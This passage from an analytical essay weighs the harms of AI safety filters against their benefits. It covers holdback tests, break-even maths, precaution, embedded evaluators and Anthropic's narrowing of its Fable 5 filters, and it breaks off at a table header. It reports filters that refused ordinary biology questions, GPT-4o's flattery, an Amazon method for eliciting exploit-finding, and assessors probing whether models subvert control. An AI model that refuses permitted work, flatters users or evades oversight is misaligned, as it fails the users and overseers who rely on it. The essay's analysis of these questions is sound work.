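A holdback, which withholds a safeguard from randomly chosen users, is reasonable when experts honestly disagree about whether the safeguard helps, a state medical researchers call equipoise, and when any harm would be minor and reversible. A filter that softens rude language would qualify. Switching off a biological weapons filter for a random 5% of accounts would be wrong, because the possible victims are strangers who never agreed to the risk. It would also be wrong to withhold a safeguard that is known to protect children or people in a suicidal crisis.

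The developer can often test the doubtful part of such a safeguard while leaving the rest in place. For example, it could give everyone the narrow filter and add the wider one for a random half. This is acceptable only if the developer would have been willing to give everyone the narrow filter alone. It could also randomly give some blocked users a refusal and others a weaker model's response, if it considers both safe.

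Another option is to compare users whose requests score just above and just below the filter's threshold. If a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.9 for danger, a request scoring 0.91 is nearly the same as one scoring 0.89, but only the first is blocked. Suppose 10% of 2,000 users just above the threshold leave within a month, compared with 6% of 2,000 just below it. Blocking then raised the departure rate by about four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to six. This method withholds nothing from anyone, but it measures the effect only on borderline requests. It also fails if users have learned to word their requests to score just below the threshold.

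If more security professionals qualify for exemption from the filter through an access programme than the developer can process at once, the developer can admit them in random order and compare those admitted with those still waiting. This would measure how much the filter hinders legitimate defenders, and the developer would exempt only people it had vetted.

### Switching a safeguard off and on

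Doctors who suspect a drug reaction sometimes stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away. If it does, and returns when the patient takes the drug again, the drug is the likely cause. A developer can test a filter the same way and repeat the test more often.

Suppose the developer tests a filter for eight weeks, switching it on in four of them picked at random. There are 70 ways to pick four weeks out of eight, so if the filter had no effect, the chance that users would abandon more tasks in every "on" week than in any "off" week would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The weeks are picked at random because a regular schedule could coincide with something else, such as the end of each month. Keeping the schedule secret also stops attackers from waiting for an "off" week.

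The test works only for harms that appear quickly and then go away. Lost trust lingers, as Anthropic found when people were still citing Fable 5's hidden safeguard months after its withdrawal. A developer also shouldn't restart a safeguard that seems to have contributed to a death, just as a doctor wouldn't restart a drug that had nearly killed a patient.

GPT-4o became less flattering after OpenAI rolled back the update, which is good evidence that the update had caused the flattery. But the rollback removed every change in the update at once, so it couldn't show which of them was responsible.

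### Several changes at once

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) explains why shipping changes together causes this confusion. An AI product combines a model with instructions, filters, memory and other components, and each can change what the next one receives. In the paper's hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report. Testing each component separately might reveal no fault, while testing the whole chatbot would show the needless report but not its cause.

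If there were two changes, a developer can separate their effects by randomly assigning users to four groups. The invented figures below show the share of users who abandon a task.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Filter on | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The filter alone adds 1.0 point and the new instructions alone add 0.5, but together they add 4.5. The other 3.0 points come from the interaction between them. Perhaps the new instructions make the model use more technical language, which the filter wrongly flags as dangerous. A developer who compared only the first and last groups might have blamed the filter for all 4.5 points and removed it, even though rewording the instructions would have prevented most of the harm.

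Each further change doubles the number of groups, so ten changes would need 1,024. The developer should release changes separately where it can, and test combinations only when two changes affect the same requests.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A developer that decides what counts as harm after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the safeguard is harmless, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will indicate harm. A critic can then cite that measure, while a defender can cite one that shows no harm. Drug trials set their stopping rules in advance for similar reasons.

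A usable rule specifies the baseline, the harm, the users, the date and the consequence. For example, the developer might commit to narrowing a filter within 14 days if, after eight weeks, the share of biologists abandoning a task is more than two percentage points higher with the filter than in the holdback group. The rule also has to account for uncertainty. If the estimate is 1.8 points with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.4, the developer can say the increase is within the limit, and a critic can reply that the true increase may exceed it. A stricter rule would require action whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds two points.

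Anthropic had this problem with an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates research. In August 2026, its public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which readers of the public report couldn't have known. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

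### Outside assessors

An AI company may reward the team that builds a filter based on how many attacks it stops, and the product team based on how many people use the model. The filter's builders then have a reason to overlook wrongful refusals, and the product team has a reason to exaggerate them. Someone with no stake in either result should apply the threshold.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can use much the same tools as Anthropic's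 own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had a veto under earlier terms, although it made no redactions to that review.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations and tighter limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's and that it can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment for the work, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can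 establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't yet on the approved list. These conversations matter when judging a safeguard's harms, because staff may have noticed some that the tests missed, as GPT-4o's testers did.

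The table lists the announced tasks. Accenture's come from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and Apollo's also appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Assessor | Developer | Announced task |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess and report on the risks of its models |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test safeguards |
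| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Examine whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in a large training run and test the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' internal activity to monitor and debug training |

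None of these tasks is to measure the harm that safeguards cause users. Accenture's task comes closest, because a test of safeguards could include wrongful blocks as well as missed attacks, and the firm knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators can inform the public about benefits as well as risks. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about filters that block customers.

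An assessor who looks only for missed dangers will tend to recommend stronger safeguards, while nobody with similar access reports the harm those safeguards do. The companies could correct this by giving assessors the results of holdbacks and silent runs, and a random sample of blocked requests. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, whose responders had requests blocked in this way in July. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which includes most filters.

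Assessors also need a definite claim to check. Cotra argues that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove. Claims about the harm a safeguard does would be easier to test. If a developer stated that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests from hospital staff, an assessor could check that by reading a random sample of those requests.

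## Weighing frequent small harms against rare large ones

A filter may cost thousands of people a little time each month and prevent a disaster once in many years, if ever. A developer can put both effects into one formula:

net value = (*B* × *TP*) − (*C* × *FP*)

*TP* is the number of harmful requests the filter catches (true positives), and *B* is the average harm each catch prevents. *B* is far smaller than the harm of an attack, because most people who send such requests would fail, find the answer elsewhere or never act on it. *FP* is the number of false positives, and *C* is the average harm each one does. All four must cover the same period and use the same baseline. If *TP* × *B* − *FP* × *C* is negative, the filter does net harm relative to that baseline.

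### Break-even sums

Nobody knows *B* for a weapons filter, but the developer can calculate the value at which the filter breaks even, which is *B* = *C* × *FP* / *TP*. The filter in the earlier example made 95 catches and 9,999 false positives in a million requests. If each false positive wastes $2 worth of the user's time, each catch must avert about $210 of expected harm for the filter to break even. If the harm is a $1 billion disaster, each catch would have to lower its probability by about 1 in 4.8 million.

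If one false positive in 1,000 costs $50,000, perhaps because a company under attack loses a day, the average cost rises from $2 to about $52. The break-even point rises to about $5,470 per catch, or a chance of about 1 in 183,000. Ten people bear 96% of the cost. A developer who looked only at typical blocks would set the break-even point too low by a factor of 26.

The filter is worth using only if it also does better than a narrower one. The narrow filter in the first hypothetical case caught 90 harmful requests and blocked 2,000 harmless ones. The table gives the break-even value of catching one harmful request, with the equivalent chance of a $1 billion disaster in brackets.

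| Comparison | At $2 per false positive | At $52 per false positive |
|---|---|---|
| This filter instead of none (95 catches, 9,999 false positives) | $210 (1 in 4.8 million) | $5,470 (1 in 183,000) |
| This filter instead of the narrow one (5 more catches, 7,999 more false positives) | $3,200 (1 in 313,000) | $83,200 (1 in 12,000) |

Each of the last five catches has to be worth about 15 times as much as the average catch, so a filter can easily pass the first test but fail the second.

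Researchers have judged airport security in the same way. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) assumed that an attack would cost $2 billion to $50 billion and that scanners would cut the risk by 5% to 10%. On average, the scanners would pay for themselves only if more than one attack every two years would otherwise come through US airports. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart also count as a cost of security the delays to passengers whom officials wrongly match to the no-fly list, a harm much like the wrongful block.

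The result depends heavily on which disaster the analyst assumes. According to an article in Nieman Watchdog, the extra $75 billion a year the US was spending on domestic security would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 to break even. That number seems absurdly high partly because the bomb would have done only about $100 million of damage. The spending was also meant to prevent much larger attacks, so a developer should work out the break-even point for disasters of several sizes.

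### What a catch might be worth

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate for biology. It multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely deaths. Righetti supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion if each life is valued at $8.75 million.

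To apply this to the example, suppose that the world's AI services handle 100 billion requests a month and that the risk is spread evenly among them. A service with a million requests a month then accounts for about $1 million of expected harm a year. Its filter's false positives cost about $240,000 a year at $2 each and $6.2 million at $52 each. The filter therefore passes at $2 and fails at $52, so the result depends on the average cost of a wrongful block, which nobody has measured.

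Whether the filter passes also depends on the true number of deaths a year with AI assistance, for which Righetti's 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000. The filter fails even at $2 if the number is near the bottom of that range, and passes even at $52 if it is near the top. Righetti's central figure of 14,000 is probably too low for this purpose, because it appears to be the median of the simulations, and the formula needs the mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Multiplying the central estimates for the chance of an epidemic (1.05%) and its toll (2.5 million) gives about 26,000. Righetti's estimate also covers only one kind of attack.

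Other experts expect safeguards to remove much of this risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law made DNA suppliers screen their orders. That reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. The forecast combined the two measures, so it doesn't show how much the AI safeguards alone would reduce the risk.

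These estimates go out of date quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the chatbots of the time added no meaningful risk beyond that of the internet, which would have made *B* close to zero. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most of the institute's forecasters had not expected before 2030.

### Net benefit

Doctors make the same trade-off when they decide whom to test or treat. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, weigh the two kinds of error by asking for the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. With this threshold probability, they don't need to assign a value to either one.

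Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use prostate biopsies as their example. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If *N* is the number of people and *t* is the threshold, then:

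net benefit = *TP*/*N* − (*FP*/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

In the example, 10 of every 100 men have a dangerous cancer. A test correctly flags four of them and wrongly flags nine of the other 90. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9, or 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying all 100 men has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9, or zero.

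Net benefit is the balance formula in different units. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who subtracted a loss for each false positive from a profit for each true positive. Dividing by the profit gives net benefit, so the analyst needs only the ratio of *C* to *B*.

For a filter, the threshold *t* is the lowest chance of harm at which someone would block a request. The example filter has a positive net benefit only if *t*/(1 − *t*) is less than 95/9,999, so *t* must be below 0.94%. The filter is therefore better than no filter only for someone who would block a request with less than a 0.94% chance of being harmful. The table shows the net benefit of three policies per million requests, counting each harmful request caught as 1. Having no filter always scores zero.

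| Would block a request if its chance of being harmful is at least | Narrow filter | This filter | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69.8 | −6.0 | −10,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 79.9 | 44.8 | −4,925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88.0 | 85.0 | −901 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.0 | 94.9 | 90.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |

Having no filter is best for anyone whose threshold is above about 1 in 23. The narrow filter is best between about 1 in 23 and 1 in 1,600, and the example filter is best between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 198,000. Below that, closing the service is better. The view that no number of refusals could outweigh one missed attack therefore implies closing the service.

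By running this filter instead of none, a developer acts as if catching one attack were worth at least 105 wrongful blocks, even if it says it won't trade one off against the other. It should publish the ratio it uses, and use different ratios for different subjects, because missing a request for malware is much less dangerous than missing a request for a pandemic virus.

### The case for precaution

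Break-even calculations assume that the loss is finite and that society recovers from it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that these calculations fail for "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. Taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once may look reasonable, but after 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it exceeds 99%. An AI service that answers millions of requests takes risks repeatedly in this way.

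Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is irreversible, so no ordinary benefit can offset a real chance of it. They also reject a clean safety record as evidence of safety, since the first failure could leave no chance to recover. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever proposes the risky step. For AI, it would fall on a developer who wants to release a model without a filter, not on one who wants to add a filter.

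An early paper on chatbots and pandemics, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), similarly held that failure in this field would be too harmful to take chances. It proposed removing the most dangerous publications from the training data, and argued that this would harm no use of the models except future research in the affected fields. By that account, all of the harm would fall on researchers such as virologists.

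The argument from ruin covers only some safeguards. Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy limited enough to treat differently. By the same test, the argument covers a filter on pandemic biology, because a virus spreads, but not filters on explosives or drug doses, where the harm stays local. The balance formula still applies to those filters. But even an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure, would be a catastrophe from which humanity would recover.

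In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more moderate case that doesn't need infinite costs. He argues that regulators who don't know how likely or large an irreversible harm is should buy an "option", which means paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Suppose a study will show in six months whether a model really helps people make weapons, and there is a 10% chance that it does. If the model does help and has no filter during those six months, instructions will leak that cause $50 million of expected harm, and adding a filter later won't recall them. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $5 million, while six months of the example filter cost about $3.1 million at $52 per false positive. The developer should keep the filter on, even though the study will probably show that it wasn't needed.

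People and institutions may also take too little precaution. Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) points out that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a huge loss, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. AI companies have a similar incentive, because refusals annoy paying customers immediately. According to the 2023 paper on chatbots, the damages from an AI-assisted pandemic could exceed the value of any company. Since a company can't pay more than it is worth, the threat of a lawsuit would not make it account for the full harm.

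### The case against precaution

Precaution can cause irreversible harm. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. If a filter causes a one-week delay to a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 190 people die, a loss of $1.7 billion at Righetti's value per life. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a delay each month would raise the example filter's break-even point from $5,470 to about $23,000 per catch.

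Defenders of the filter can argue that biologists have other models, colleagues and textbooks, so one company's filter will seldom delay a treatment by a week. That is plausible for a single blocked question but less so for a field that depends on AI for most of its work. Nobody has measured such delays. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against forecasts of engineered pandemics, and its main measure of danger is the increase in risk that new technology brings. A fair comparison for a filter would likewise weigh the risk it removes against the delay it causes, leaving out diseases and attacks that would happen either way.

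A filter can also hinder the people who would respond to an attack, as Hugging Face's team found. Suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 0.8%, but hinders vaccine researchers enough to raise the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 26%. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises slightly, from 0.2% to 0.208%, even though the filter would look like a success if we counted only the attacks it prevented.

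The reply is that defenders are easier to identify than attackers, so a developer can exempt them from the filter. But exemptions can come too late for people who become defenders in the middle of an attack, so a precautionary argument for a filter is much stronger if the developer has already arranged the exemptions.

Philosophers worry most about the objection that tiny probabilities can justify any restriction. At $8.75 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $70 quadrillion. If each catch removes a 1 in 13 trillion chance of extinction, the example filter breaks even at $52 per false positive. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below that. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero justifies the filter, and the same reasoning would support closing the service. It would also support removing the filter, since the filter might block the one researcher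 who could stop a natural plague. With an infinite loss on both sides, the formula gives no answer.

Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by applying the precautionary principle only to genuine risks of ruin. They treat some risks as practically zero because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. To invoke the principle, a developer would therefore have to describe a plausible way for a model's answer to cause harm that spreads worldwide. This requirement excludes far-fetched dangers but leaves many cases unclear, because there is no comparable natural record for AI.

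In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts weak versions of precaution, which say only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate, but he argues that strong versions are paralysing because acting and not acting both carry risks. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* answers this line of criticism that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. Saving energy, for instance, could make many offshore oil wells unnecessary at no appreciable risk. A chatbot filter comes close to that example if it blocks explanations of how to make a virus more contagious and affects few other questions, but not if it blocks almost all biology.

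### Who bears the harm, and whether money can measure it

Wrongful blocks mostly affect users, who chose the service and can leave it. The victims of an attack would mostly be strangers who gained nothing from the model, and nobody can opt out of a pandemic. Taleb and colleagues similarly distinguish a person who risks everything they own from a policymaker who risks everyone's survival. This difference is a good reason to give more weight to the strangers' risk than to the users' convenience.

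The people a filter harms may not have consented to that harm either. Users rarely know what a filter will block when they sign up, and if it turns away a nurse, the patient never agreed to that. The weighing should therefore compare similar harms, setting harm to patients against harm to attack victims, and lost working time against lost working time. Otherwise a developer could use the attack victims' lack of consent to dismiss harm to people who consented no more than the victims did.

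Developers can compensate some of the people they harm, for example by refunding a subscription or giving a biologist priority for an exemption. Compensation makes a concentrated burden easier to justify, but only if the developer actually provides it. A filter that mainly blocks one profession or speakers of one language shouldn't be considered justified just because its benefits to everyone else could in theory cover the losses of the people it blocks.

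Converting harms to money can also hide important differences between them. If a life is valued at $8.75 million, one death for every 175,000 wrongful blocks adds $50 to the average cost of a block. The example filter makes 9,999 wrongful blocks per million requests, so at a million requests a month, its blocks would cause one death about every 17 or 18 months. The formula gives the same result for the earlier case, in which one block in 1,000 cost $50,000, even though many people would accept those financial losses but not the deaths.

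Pricing lives can reasonably be defended, because the figure of $8.75 million describes how people trade money against small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $875 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean that anyone may kill a person for that sum. In a 2008 essay, Sunstein quotes critics who find it hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss, and replies that people do put prices on the risk of such losses. But what people will pay depends on what they earn. If a developer valued each user's time or safety by local income, wrongful blocks in poor countries would count as almost harmless, so it should use the same values for everyone.

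The same essay offers a second way to understand irreversible loss. Some goods are incommensurable, which means that they differ in kind from money and from each other, not that they are infinitely valuable. A developer can respect this difference by listing expected deaths, serious injuries, lost hours and financial losses separately before converting anything into dollars. If the filter prevents more deaths than it causes and otherwise only wastes time, the developer has to judge only whether the lives saved are worth the time. If it prevents some deaths and causes others, the developer can compare the two numbers directly. In both cases, readers who reject the price of $8.75 million can still use the analysis.

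### Whether such effects can be weighed at all

The sums above leave out indirect effects. An effective filter might persuade a company to release a more dangerous model sooner, or convince the public that the problem is solved. *Quotes*, by the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, collects such worries about AI safety work. It includes the writer Wei Dai's argument that solving problems executives can easily see may do harm by bringing the release forward, which leaves less time for the problems they can't see. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to judge an intervention good or bad "without making an arbitrary call".

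DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) argues from three premises that concern for the total good, taken alone, gives us no reason to prefer any action to another. First, to prefer one action for the good of everyone, we need reason to expect that an ideally rational version of ourselves would judge its total consequences better. Second, if our understanding of those consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that ideal self would judge. Third, our understanding is that coarse, because many possible consequences haven't occurred to us. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

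Suppose a filter's total value lies between −$6 million and +$24 million, and nothing makes one figure in that range more reasonable than another. Choosing the midpoint of $9 million would then be arbitrary. On DiGiovanni's view, the filter is better than no filter only if its value is positive throughout the range, so we can't say whether it is better or worse.

One reply is that unknown effects are as likely to help as to harm, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing their direction doesn't make them exactly balanced. Another reply, from a commenter on *Cluelessness*, is that the argument never gives people a reason to prefer another action, so they may as well do what they had already planned. DiGiovanni thinks they would then be acting without the justification they claim. The commenter is right that a developer must do something, but their reply favours whatever the developer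 already preferred, whether that was to use a filter or not.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* lists eight, including political polarisation and faster AI progress. Its author still estimates about a 60% chance that AI safety work so far has done more good than harm, but admits that this estimate could easily change.

In August 2026 a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds. One of the winners, Magnus Vinding, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of preference. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The example filter has a midpoint of 9 and a half-width of 15, and having no filter scores exactly zero, so the filter is preferable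 to a degree of 9/15, or 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that its whole range was above zero.

A judge objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. In the example, if the bottom of the range were −$26 million instead of −$6 million, the midpoint would fall to −$1 million and the formula would slightly favour having no filter.

Another prize-winning essay defends a version of "bracketing", which asks whether a choice is better or worse for each person and sets aside those for whom nobody can tell. For a filter, that would leave the blocked nurse, the delayed researcher and the likely victims of an attack, and set aside most people in the distant future. DiGiovanni's argument is also weakest for a limited decision like this one, because it concerns consequences across the whole universe, and DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options in much simpler problems. A developer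 can therefore still judge how a filter will affect its users and likely victims over the next year, as long as it doesn't present this as a judgment of the filter's effects for all time.

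## Narrowing a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its biology and cybersecurity filters

A developer whose safeguard harms people can keep it, narrow it, soften its effect, let verified users bypass it, replace it or remove it. Anthropic tried several of these options with Claude Fable 5 between June and November 2026. It launched the model with filters that sent almost every biology question, and much cybersecurity work, to a weaker model. It later narrowed both filters and opened programmes for vetted professionals. The filters now affect far fewer users, but Anthropic has published much less about how many dangerous requests the narrower versions miss.

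### Six possible responses

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | It prevents more harm than it causes, and no available alternative does better | The same people go on bearing the cost |
| Narrow it | Harmless requests differ in content from dangerous ones | More attacks may get through |
| Soften its effect | The filter can't tell the two apart, but a weaker answer still helps | The weaker model must itself be safe |
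| Admit verified users | The same request is harmless from some people and dangerous from others | Checks are slow and intrusive, and some honest people can't pass them |
| Replace it | Another safeguard protects as well and does less harm | Protection may lapse during the change |
| Remove it | It prevents almost nothing that a realistic alternative wouldn't | Nobody can recall dangerous information once it is out |

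Whether to narrow a filter or verify users depends on what makes a request harmless. "What is a cell?" is harmless whoever asks it, so a better filter can let it through. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask how to grow the same virus in the same words. The AI company then has to find out who is asking or give everyone a weaker answer.

A fallback gives everyone a weaker model's answer. Suppose the main model answers 90 of a nurse's 100 questions well, and the weaker model answers 80 well. The nurse loses ten good answers if the safeguard diverts all 100 questions to the weaker model, and 90 if it refuses them all. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also calls a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

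Protection can lapse when a developer replaces a safeguard, as happened with Anthropic's data storage rule. At launch, the company required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days so it could spot attacks spread over many requests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a substitute that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. The substitute wasn't ready, and in the meantime the company let eligible customers use the model with no stored data.

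### Why the biology filter began so wide

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June, Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and its models had improved at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, despite having no training for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

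The launch filter therefore covered most biology and chemistry requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a general test by Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions, and that Vals AI, another testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, found that the filter diverted "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, a statistics calculator for clinical trials and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish.

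Anthropic wrote in August that it had expected this frustration, and that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. The revised filter arrived 59 days after launch, but Fable 5 was available for only about 40 of those days because of the export-control suspension from June 12 to July 1. For those 40 days, the wide filter was better than a delay, since biologists would have had to use an Opus model either way.

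The decision is harder to defend when the alternative is a filter with a few simple exceptions. School biology textbooks explain what a cell is, so answering that question doesn't help an attacker. Anthropic could reply that attackers can disguise dangerous requests as textbook questions, so it had to test each exception before allowing it.

### How Anthropic rewrote the biology filter

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, a list of allowed and disallowed content, so it revised that first. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then updated the training data to match. For instance, an exception for interpreting lab results might add examples of patients asking about their blood tests, labeled as allowed. Finally, Anthropic retrained the classifier and checked that it still "generally"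 caught harmful and dual-use research while letting more ordinary questions through.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Professional biologists gained little, because Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. But by then that model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users lost less with each remaining fallback.

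The size of the fall suggests whom the launch filter had been hindering. Of every 1,000 biology requests that it diverted, about 850 were questions that the new filter allows, many of them presumably from patients, students and health workers. At most about 150 concerned the research that Anthropic still blocks. The researchers doing that work probably lost more per person, because they couldn't use the model for their main work, and they bear most of the burden that remains after the revision.

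This reasoning depends on which requests Anthropic counted. In August it reported an 85% fall in "biology-related fallbacks". In September it wrote that the filters fired 85% less often on *harmless* questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is correct, we can't infer how many of the original fallbacks came from research.

The benefit also differs between products. Suppose biology causes 80% of the fallbacks in a chat app and 10% of those in a programming tool. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower total fallbacks by 68% in the app but only 8.5% in the tool, a change most programmers would hardly notice.

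### The cybersecurity filter

Anthropic widened its cybersecurity filter before narrowing it. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify exploitable flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, a new classifier blocked this technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

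Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside estimate of how much the safeguard reduced the model's performance. The share of software engineering tasks the model solved on its first attempt fell by roughly 10 percentage points, to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores on other professional work barely changed. Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, though other changes between the two releases could also have affected the scores.

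The wider filter probably prevented little harm. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. But without the wider filter, the suspension may have lasted longer, because the US government had imposed the export control after learning of Amazon's findings.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a narrower filter and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that phrase refers to the July filter, part of the improvement only reversed the July tightening. Suppose the filter intervened 10 times per 1,000 sessions in June and 20 times in July. A 60% cut would reduce that to eight, only a fifth below the June rate.

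Anthropic also had a commercial reason to narrow the filter. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The company benefits when customers use several models.

### Better accuracy or a different policy

A filter can intervene less because it makes fewer mistakes or because the developer has decided to allow more. Fable 5.1's filter did both. The rules that Anthropic published after the July release show what it had meant to block before:

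| Category | Examples | Fable 5's filter after July 1 |
|---|---|---|
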